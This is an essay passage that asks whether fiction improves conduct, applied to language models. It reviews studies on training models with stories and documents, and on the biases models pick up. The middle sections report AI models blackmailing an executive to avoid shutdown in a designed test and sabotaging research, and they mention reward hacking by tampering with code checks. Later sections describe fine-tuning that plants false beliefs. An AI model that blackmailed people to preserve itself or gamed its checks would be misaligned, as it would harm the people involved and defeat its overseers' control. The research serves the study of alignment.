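Another reply to the argument against novels is that its first premise is false of many novels. In *The Banality of Empathy*, published in The New York Review of Books, the novelist Namwali Serpell accepts much of Bloom's criticism but thinks narrative art can do something better than rouse empathy. She draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who recommended considering an issue from the standpoints of many absent people while still thinking for oneself. Arendt did not regard this as empathy, because the thinker doesn't try to feel what the others feel. She traced this impartiality to Homer, who praised the Trojan Hector as well as his Greek enemy Achilles.

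In *Middlemarch*, for example, Dorothea Brooke, a young woman with high ideals, marries Edward Casaubon, a cold and elderly scholar, and for many chapters readers see mostly her disappointment. Then the narrator begins a sentence about Dorothea, breaks off to ask "but why always Dorothea?", and turns to Casaubon's loneliness and fear of failure. A reader who has felt only for Dorothea has to reconsider the marriage. Batson's students never had to reconsider their sympathy for Sheri in this way, because they did not hear from the children ahead of her on the list.

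Kogut and Ritov's experiment with two appeals also gives this reply some support, because people who could compare the group with the single child tended to choose the group. But in a later experiment by Small and her colleagues, people who saw both the girl's picture and the statistics gave $1.43 on average, while those who saw only the picture gave $2.38. That result comes from the same group of experiments that Maier and colleagues failed to reproduce, so it may be wrong. If it is right, readers who learn to compare may direct their help better but give less.

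Even the longest novel can present only a few dozen people as individuals. Weighing Casaubon's unhappiness against Dorothea's in *Middlemarch* is good practice for judging a quarrel between friends, but it gives no practice in the arithmetic a health minister needs when choosing between a hundred patients and ten thousand.

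## Whether training on stories changes how a language model acts

Keen objects that readers can feel strongly for a character without going on to help anyone. This objection does not apply directly to language models, because developers can change what a model does without giving it any feelings.

A model's actions can still contradict what it says about morality. It might write a good essay on why blackmail is wrong and then, in another setting where it controls an email account, send a blackmail threat. Posner's complaint that talking about ethics does not improve conduct therefore applies to models too, even though saying and doing are closer together in a model than in a person, since a model acts by writing text that other software carries out. The complaint is also easier to test on models because researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times.

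### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test in which a model manages the email of an invented firm, Summit Bridge. The model learns from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, and two models from other companies did so in 80 per cent. Anthropic had designed the test to elicit blackmail and said it had not seen the models do this in real use, so the figures don't measure how often models blackmail people outside the test.

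Some of the models' answers clearly show the gap between words and acts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints a typical one, in which the model calls its plan "an ethical gray area" and notes that it could count as blackmail, but decides to use the affair anyway because the stakes are high.

Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, attribute this behavior to a gap in the model's training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. This had worked well enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare the model to act on its own. The researchers think the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story, and continued it as science fiction often does, with an AI that protects itself.

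One piece of evidence comes from a related test, in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model behaved worse when playing someone else. The result doesn't show that the worse behaviour came from science fiction.

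A critical post, *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, similarly argues that Anthropic's research has little to do with hyperstition, the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence. The model could also have learned blackmail from the many stories in which people blackmail each other, or from the convention that a secret revealed early in a plot will matter later. Training on stories about good AIs might suppress the behaviour whichever explanation is right, just as aspirin can relieve headaches with different causes.

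### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues tested their explanation by training a model on different stories. To produce them, they used a base model, which has been pretrained but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. They showed it Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, and prompted it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives up to it. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, or about ten million words, and fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. They compared this model with a copy that had received the same fine-tuning but no stories.

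The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less often in tests where it could gain by acting unethically. Kutasov and colleagues write that the stories were not specifically about blackmail and did not target the situations in the tests. The Next Web instead reported that the fictional AIs were cornered in the same kinds of scenarios as Claude, which would have meant that the stories came close to giving the model the answers.

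This is the best evidence that stories alone can change what a model does. The improvement also went beyond the events in the stories, and West wanted proof that novels can have that kind of effect. But the stories and the tests were all about an AI. The model only had to apply the behaviour of AI characters to the AI it was playing, which is a much shorter step than the one Keen describes, where a reader has to extend concern for a character to real people.

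The most quoted figure from this research is a fall from 65 to 19 per cent in how often the model blackmailed the executive in the test. However, Anthropic got this result by training on stories together with many documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, so the figure doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

In a more direct comparison, the researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the documents they were already using. Blackmail and other misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. If the documents alone had left the blackmail rate at 30 per cent, for example, adding the stories would have brought it down to between 10 and 23 per cent. But the stories also enlarged the training material, and the researchers found that larger collections of documents reduced blackmail further. To show that stories have a special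 value, they would need to compare adding the stories with adding another 30 million tokens of documents.

Many of these stories showed an AI dealing calmly with ordinary but difficult conversations. The narrator described the AI's inner life and reasons for acting, the kind of detail Nussbaum values in Henry James. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the psychological detail helps, but they accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

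### Whether the effect lasts

Later training can undo what a model learned from stories, much as human readers forget novels. After the stages already described, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards some of its attempts. Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, and the three that had trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage over the fourth.

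The researchers say in their introduction that the benefits of both documents and stories persisted, but this test used models trained on constitution documents and did not examine stories on their own. The reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Good behaviour would be harder to preserve under training that rewards bad behaviour. For instance, a programming model may learn to earn a high score by tampering with the checks on its code, which researchers call reward hacking. Models that learn this sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated ways.

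Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the wider misbehaviour that follows from reward hacking. People may be similar. Someone who grew up on good novels may well learn to cheat if he takes a job that pays him to do it.

Anthropic wrote the constitution, produced the stories and ran the tests on its own models, which is another reason for caution. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might get different results and that their tests cover only a limited set of situations. The limited coverage matters because a low rate of misbehavior in one test may not carry over to other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still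 misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios.

### Teaching a model to give advice

Some evidence from language models now counts against Posner's complaint about moral talk. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one, the security architect of a power grid asks whether to let software respond to attacks without waiting for human approval. The model helps the user think through the decision but says that people at the utility should choose the threshold. In these conversations, the model faces no dilemma itself and takes no action.

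After training on only 3 million tokens of such advice, the model almost never took the unethical option in the tests, where it had to act itself. Training on examples of good conduct was much less efficient. About 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations like those in the tests reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values.

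The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. So practice in talking about ethics was not enough, and the model had to learn from advice that someone had already judged to be good.

This result differs from the surveys of ethics professors, whose stricter views on meat did not show in what they ate. A professor who gives up meat has to resist an appetite and change a habit, and his lectures don't alter either. Training a model on advice changes the same parameters that produce its actions, so it can affect both the advice it gives and how it acts. The result is therefore poor evidence about people, though it refutes any claim that moral talk can never change conduct.

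The gap between words and acts remains. After training on the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. Kutasov and colleagues think this suggests that the model has not fully adopted the character of Claude. A model can apparently learn what a good character believes without always answering as that character, much as a reader can describe Maggie Verver's tact without being tactful.

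Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra looked for the gap more directly in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). They asked models how much they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values. The choices often did not match the stated values, and the size of the mismatch varied between models and situations. But the models were still only answering questions about described actions, and they might behave differently when they can carry out an action, such as sending an email.

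### Attempts outside Anthropic

The most thorough independent study is *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They pretrained several models from scratch, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

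A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned answer 45 per cent of the time. When the researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of the training text, the figure fell to 31 per cent. This is better evidence than Anthropic's that writing about AI contributes to misalignment, because the researchers removed the suspected cause instead of adding a remedy. But the filter removed news and technical writing as well as science fiction, so the result does not show that stories caused the difference.

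When the researchers instead added documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations, the figure fell to 9 per cent. On a separate set of questions with no matching documents, it fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Much of the benefit remained after later training.

Training on stories had a much smaller effect. The researchers tried two collections connected with a project called Hyperstition AI. The first, which Aaron describes in *Silicon Morality Plays*, consists of five thousand machine-written novels that retell public-domain plots with an AI added. In the new *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a helpful AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". The second collection contains lengthy short stories about benevolent, angel-like beings, set in places such as ancient Egypt and Song Dynasty China. The researchers trained models on this collection and then told each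 model that it was one of these beings.

Tice and colleagues call their results with stories negative. Both collections did substantially worse than the targeted documents, even though the rewritten novels supplied about 880 million tokens and the documents about 500 million. The angel stories did have some effect, since a model told to act as one of the beings did better than the model trained on ordinary web text. In *special persona training hyperstition progress report 2*, a member of the team that wrote these stories calls the findings "mildly positive" but has become more pessimistic about using fiction to shape a model's character, because dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories.

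Novels may have done badly because they spend most of their words on plot, scenery and other characters. Tice and colleagues also point out that the documents closely resembled the test questions, while the stories mostly showed good behaviour when little was at stake. Larger models might be better at applying lessons from such stories to more serious situations. The successful documents included some science-fiction passages and film summaries, so fiction seems to have helped when it dealt directly with the decisions in the test.

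In effect, Tice and colleagues compared stories with plain descriptions of good behaviour, and the descriptions worked better. For a developer who wants a model to behave in a particular way, describing that behaviour thousands of times appears to be more efficient than writing fiction about it.

These tests were multiple-choice, and Tice and colleagues say they measure tendencies "rather than execution". OpenAI followed up on the same hypothesis in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (midtraining is a late stage of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text). The follow-up again found a gap between what models say and what they do. Documents about aligned AIs improved models' behaviour in conversation. When models had to act with tools, the documents helped on some of the tests they targeted but did not broadly improve results on tests of scheming.

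The follow-up also found that documents about badly behaved AIs usually helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones after the models had later training. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that their model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs behaved better after later training than the one trained on ordinary web text. Perhaps both kinds of document teach a model to recognise the relevant situations, and later training teaches it what to do in them. If so, a story's subject may matter more than whether its characters behave well, and Anthropic's worry about evil AIs in science fiction may be exaggerated.

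### Practising on dilemmas from four novels

All of these stories were about AIs or similar beings. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, an October 2026 study by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet at Google DeepMind, instead used moral dilemmas from the classic novels *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue better about dilemmas also judges them better.

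They first had a large model extract 185 dilemmas and write each one in logical form, as a situation and two duties. In *Les Misérables*, for example, the escaped convict Jean Valjean learns that a court is about to condemn another man in his place. He has a duty to save the man by confessing, and another to stay free and look after the people who depend on him. A logic program checked that Valjean could fulfil either duty in that situation, but not both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The check ruled out easy compromises but could not establish which duty was more important.

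A small model then argued each dilemma from five ethical points of view, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. Each time, it wrote eight arguments and compared every pair twice, once in each order, for 56 comparisons. Training rewarded the arguments the model itself preferred. The model did not train on the text of the novels, so the study does not test the effect of reading them. It is closer to Posner's example of students discussing the dilemmas in old books.

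The researchers tested the model before and after this training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that change when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged replies to people seeking advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals chosen for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

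The model became steadier and more direct, but its moral sycophancy (here, siding with whoever tells the story) hardly changed. If a husband and wife each described the same quarrel, the model would still often tell each of them that they were in the right. It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's description of the problem, and slightly worse at picking the moral of a fable.

The result for fables is hard to interpret because one tale can support several morals, as Landy's example from Chaucer does. *MORABLES* (2025), which introduced the fable test, also reports that even large models rely partly on memorisation. But a model that had become a better judge should not have done worse. The other measures don't show better judgment either, since a model can give the same wrong verdict every time.

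The improvement in steadiness was also limited to giving advice, where the model had learned to deliver firm verdicts. When it had to judge which of two human-written arguments was better, reversing their order changed its choice in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

To find out whether literature made a difference, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained another copy of the model on dilemmas that a machine had invented without using any novels. Its verdicts were about as steady, and its style changed in much the same way. It was less direct than the copy trained on dilemmas from novels, which is the only difference the researchers confidently attribute to the novels. It was also more sycophantic by 4.6 percentage points, but they don't credit the novels with this difference, because a third copy, trained on the dilemmas from novels with a technical change to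 the training, was also more sycophantic than the first, by 3.7 points. They trained each version only once, so the results could differ if they repeated the training.

Arguing over dilemmas from great novels made the model talk more confidently without improving its judgment, which would not surprise Posner. However, the study does not show that such practice can never work, because the model was small and its only feedback came from its own preferences, so no one else told it when it was wrong.

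Practice may have more effect when the training rewards better conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered. This is again a developer's report on its own models, and it did not compare scenarios with stories. But it suggests that a developer can get broad improvements in behaviour without using fiction.

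Anthropic's success and DeepMind's failure do not contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things. Anthropic tested whether a model would send a threatening email when it had the chance, while DeepMind tested a model's verdicts and advice. Nobody has yet reported testing whether the DeepMind model would blackmail an executive if it had access to email and knew his secret. It might decline, even though it did poorly on fables.

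### Selection as a method

Posner complained that Nussbaum chose novels that already agreed with her. Anthropic goes much further, because it decides on the values first and then has a machine write stories to fit them. The stories could not correct the constitution, since the researchers wanted only stories that agreed with it. If Posner is right that a work chosen in this way only illustrates its chooser's ethics, his objection applies even more clearly to these stories.

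A developer can accept all of this. Anthropic only needs a model that does not blackmail people, whereas Nussbaum needed to show that literature is a source of moral insight. The developer's method is to select the right text, and *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) shows how much that selection matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

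Suitable stories are also cheap to produce. In *TF1-EN-3M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2025) used small models to write three million fables, each with an explicit moral. Their preferred model could write a thousand for about 14 cents. Other models scored the fables for qualities such as grammar, creativity and moral clarity. Those scores do not measure whether training on the fables makes a model behave better, and Posner would point out that a fable can have a clear moral without affecting conduct.

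Selecting stories works just as well for people with bad aims. Tice and colleagues warn that any technique for shaping a model's values could also be used to give it bad ones. A schoolteacher's reading list carries the same danger, but students also learn from parents, friends and other books. A developer controls far more of what a model learns from, and one choice affects everyone who uses the model. Whether the stories do good therefore depends on the people who write the constitution and on how well they test the result.

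None of this shows that literature as such improves models. To test Posner's thesis about immersion in literature, researchers would have to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with the classics and one with the same amount of other text, and compare how they act. The rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* comes closest to a test with classic novels, and it had little success. But Twain's original already contains a moral decision, when Huck chooses to help Jim escape from slavery although he believes he will go to hell for it. Tice and colleagues tested only the version with the AI companion, so we don't know whether the original would have done better.

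## Whether language models take over bias and error from fiction

Bloom's objection to empathy could also apply to language models, because a model could favour the same people that empathy favours without feeling anything. People care more about one child they can picture than about a million they can't, so they write charity appeals, news stories and novels about the one child. A model that learns to predict this writing may learn to favour that child too. If a charity used the model to sort requests for money, the other children would lose out, just as they would under a director guided by empathy.

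### Donations to one child or to millions

The most direct test is *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which adapted the donation experiments of Small and of Kogut and Ritov for 16 models and collected nearly 52,000 answers. In the basic experiment, each model gets a prompt in which it has earned five dollars and may give any whole-dollar amount to Save the Children. One version of the appeal describes a single named victim, and the other gives statistics about millions of hungry people. The average donation was $4.06 with the named victim and $3.79 with the statistics.

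Raiyan reports this as an effect size of 0.22, about twice the human average of 0.10 in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. The comparison is misleading because some models hardly vary their answers, which turns small differences into large effect sizes. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave five cents less to the named victim than to the millions, which counts as an effect of -0.30. The difference in dollars is easier to interpret. It averaged 27 cents, compared with $1.66 among the people in Small's first experiment, who were giving away real money.

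The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Named victim | Statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained to follow instructions | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained only | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | -$0.05 |
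| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | -$0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | -$0.68 |

Bloom's objection therefore applies to some models and not to others.

Raiyan also varied the number of victims. As it rose from one to three million, the average gift fell from $3.29 to $2.38. In another experiment, a single patient and a group of eight, both described in full, each received about $3.60. Raiyan counts the equal gifts as neglect of quantity. They are defensible, though, because five dollars buys the same amount of medicine whether one person is ill or eight are, while giving less because more people need help is much harder to defend.

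Bloom recommends reasoning about what will do the most good, and Raiyan's results suggest that the kind of reasoning matters. The gap between the named victim and the millions grew from 17 cents to 42 when the models were told only to think step by step, but disappeared when they were told to think about lives saved per dollar. Raiyan suspects that a model told only to reason produces one sympathetic justification after another, but has not yet checked this against the models' reasoning.

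Two other remedies worked less well. The models could nearly always define the identifiable victim effect, but explaining it to them before the appeal widened the gap, leaving gifts to the named victim unchanged and cutting gifts to the millions by 18 cents. Raiyan likens this to Small's finding, but the gap narrowed when Small's participants learned about the bias. Showing the models both causes side by side did not remove the bias either. When they had to divide five dollars, they gave $2.47 to a girl called Rokia and $1.28 to a fund for the millions, and kept the rest. Kogut and Ritov's human participants, by contrast, tended to prefer the group when they could see both appeals.

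Most of these results have a serious problem. In nine of the ten experiments, Raiyan told the models that they were taking part in a study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction well ought to show human biases, even if it would not show them otherwise. Rokia is also the name of the girl in Small's original letter, so a model trained on articles about that research may be repeating its conclusion. The basic experiment is better evidence because some versions of it left out the instruction.

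### Taking sides

The models Raiyan tested showed only a slight geographic bias, giving named victims in places such as the United States $4.08 on average and those in sub-Saharan Africa $3.80. Much of this difference came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the first group and $2.76 to the second.

Researchers find clearer bias when they ask models about groups directly. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025), ten models generally responded more positively to an in-group than to an out-group, and the pattern extended across 240 Chinese social groups. Models that had only been pretrained were especially negative about out-groups, and training them to follow instructions partly reduced this.

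A model can even be biased in favour of itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that some models misidentified themselves, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both claiming to be Claude 2.0. Once told their true identities, the models strongly associated their own names with good words and a competitor's name with bad ones. They can't have copied this bias from fiction that praised them by name. They may have learned from almost any kind of writing that speakers generally favour themselves, or their developers may have trained them to speak well of themselves.

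*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models also rated the moral character of victims of minor harm above that of people who had suffered no harm, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. People rate victims higher too, but most of the models did so by a larger margin. A judge who used such a model could end up believing a witness because she had been hurt.

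Bloom also worries that feeling for victims makes people eager to punish. *Outraged AI*, a preprint, compares 4,068 language model agents with 1,159 adults in a task where an observer can pay to punish someone for being unfair. The models' decisions depended more on emotion than on cost. However, a model has no money to lose, so a large effect of cost would be surprising.

Some language models that seem sensitive to feelings may be overreacting to whatever a prompt stresses, whether or not it is emotional. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. Mentioning sleepless nights and anxiety completely reversed the judgment of some GPT-4 and Claude models. Spelling out the consequences of the decision also produced complete reversals, while people's judgments shifted only moderately.

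### Whether fiction is the source

None of these studies traces a bias to fiction in particular, as opposed to news, forums or later training. Raiyan mentions humanitarian narratives, persuasive appeals and public discourse as likely influences. Charity appeals are a more obvious possible source than novels, since they describe one child and then ask for money, as the experiment does.

Raiyan offers some evidence about when in training the bias appears. The effect size was 0.47 for the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B and 1.38 for the version trained to follow instructions, and Raiyan concludes that the later training amplifies the bias. In dollars, though, the two versions are close, with gaps of 86 and 99 cents. The instruction-trained version was already giving the named victim the maximum, so a higher limit might have revealed a larger gap. Since the pretrained version also favoured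 the named victim, at least part of the bias probably comes from the text it trained on, which includes novels along with everything else.

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of novels. The researchers trained two versions of BERT, an older Google language model, on two billion words each, one using only Wikipedia and the other a mixture of Wikipedia and fiction. They then tested how well each version predicted words in Wikipedia articles it had not seen. The version trained only on Wikipedia did better overall. The version trained partly on fiction did better on words such as "you" and "could", but was particularly bad at proper names.

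The same design could test fairness, which predicting words in an encyclopedia does not measure. Researchers could train larger models with and without novels and give both Raiyan's donation task. They would also need a third model trained on extra news reports, because newspapers write about individual victims too. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) suggests a method that needs less computation. It reports fine-tuning two small models on 1,000 controlled pairs of texts to find which features of wording change how they reason about animal welfare. Researchers could write pairs that describe the same famine, once as a short story and once as a report, and see which version makes a model favour the named child more.

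### What a cough means in a novel

Currie's objection starts from the fact that a sentence in a novel has to fit the story but doesn't have to be true of the world. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting that sentence whether or not it is true. A model trained on novels therefore learns what tends to happen in novels, where murder is common, long-lost brothers meet by chance and fortunes change overnight.

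Novelists seldom mention a cough that doesn't matter, for example, so novels give a false impression of how serious coughs usually are. A pale young woman who coughs early in a nineteenth-century novel will probably be dead by the end, whereas most real coughs come from colds and clear up by themselves. The novelist can still be right about the medicine, since tuberculosis killed a great many young women.

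Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90 per cent of the coughs in novels lead to a grave illness, compared with 0.1 per cent of coughs in life. A woman tells a model that she has been coughing for three days. If the model treats her message as entirely factual, it should put her risk of grave illness at 0.1 per cent. If it gives a weight of just 5 per cent to the possibility that her message is the start of a story, it will estimate the risk as

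0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 4.6%,

which is 46 times too high.

The size of the error depends on how much the model treats the message as fiction. A plain medical question resembles many factual pages, so the weight the model gives to fiction should be close to zero. The danger is greater when a situation looks like a plot. The executive's affair in Anthropic's blackmail test may have looked like one, although most secrets in real offices have no dramatic consequences.

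### Training models on false documents

A model might predict stories well without taking them for fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, to find out when models come to believe such claims. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

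To test whether the model would use a claim as well as repeat it, the researchers gave it related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. On most topics, its answers usually fitted the false claim. It generally kept to the claim even after the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and after a second model had argued against the claim for four turns. Making another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer had almost no effect on its false beliefs. By contrast, when researchers only stated a claim in the prompt, the model used it at first but often abandoned it when challenged.

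Training instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Fantasy novels are therefore unlikely to make a model treat dragons as real. A false theory of jealousy is more dangerous because it may not contradict anything the model has firmly learned. Most of the psychological claims that Currie doubts are plausible in this way.

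But Slocum and colleagues wrote their documents as if they were factual, and a novel is usually recognisable as fiction. A user of the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan, describes an informal experiment closer to the case of novels. Prefacing a document with a statement that it was false made little difference to how much a model believed it. Crediting the document to a known fiction author significantly reduced the belief, as did having a credible expert call the claim false.

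This is one person's unreviewed test. If the result holds, models do better in this respect than the people in Prentice and Gerrig's study, who were more likely to accept false claims from a story they thought was fiction. But a developer could not rely on the author's name alone, because a passage from a novel may reach a model without the name, as when someone quotes it on a forum.

Training on falsehoods can also make a model worse at recognising when something is made up. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, each on documents about a different false fact. They then asked the models whether things were real or fictional, including some that nobody had heard of, such as the Ondari River and a mineral called orrenite, and others from famous fiction, such as Hogwarts and Mordor.

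Before this training, the model gave the unknown inventions a probability of less than 1 per cent of being real. Afterwards the average was 34 per cent. For famous fiction, it rose only from 0.2 to 6 per cent, and the copies still recognised real things as well as before. The rise was probably smaller for inventions like Hogwarts because many other texts describe them as fictional, which is not the case for an invented river in a forgotten novel. However, these copies trained on documents that treated falsehoods as fact, so the result does not show that training on novels would have the same effect.

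Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to believe whatever fact they placed in a marked part of its prompt. They report that models act on false facts more when the facts are written in a narrative style. This is a reason to be wary of stories, although a narrative can be nonfiction.

Other experiments found more limited effects. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a small Llama model's unrelated beliefs stayed largely stable. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a model readily accepted an invented 2027 research finding that AIs are moral persons, but its behaviour in other contexts changed little.

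### How far developers can correct a model

Unlike a reader who knows jealousy only from Proust, a model also trains on medical textbooks, crime statistics and psychology journals. These can correct what it learns from stories, and they probably explain why the inverse cube law did not fully take hold. But a model may have the right information and fail to use it. Raiyan's models defined the identifiable victim effect but still favoured the named victim. A model might also give the correct murder rate when asked, yet overestimate the chance of murder when someone describes a rich uncle's sudden death.

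Researchers can also test models much more thoroughly than they can test readers, since a developer can choose all of a model's training text and then ask it thousands of questions. Raiyan gathered all his answers in about six weeks.

Slocum and colleagues taught models false claims, then tested them with probes, simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. The strictest probes still identified most of the claims as false, but missed the most plausible ones. Probes would therefore be least useful for detecting the subtle errors that a realistic novel might contain.

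These methods meet part of Currie's demand for evidence. They can show what a model believes and, with the right comparison, whether the belief came from novels, but not whether it is true. Beliefs about jealousy are harder to check than beliefs about cakes, which any baker can correct. Although a developer can measure precisely how strongly a model agrees with Proust about jealousy, someone would still have to study couples who stop checking each other's messages to learn whether Proust is right.

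Developers can't count on bias disappearing as models grow, either. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and finds that larger models agree more closely with human preferences. If people are partial, larger models may therefore be more partial too. Developers have to decide which human preferences to train out, and it isn't always clear what should replace them. For example, GPT-5.2 favours the millions over the named victim, even though five dollars may do her as much good as it would do anyone else.

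Retraining can also make the test that revealed the problem unreliable. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a false fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt, and it then did so more often. They warn that the model may only have learned to omit the source, without believing the fact any more. A developer who trained a model to give equal sums to Rokia and to the millions would face the same doubt. The model might pass Raiyan's test every time and still favour whoever wrote the most moving letter when it sorted real applications.
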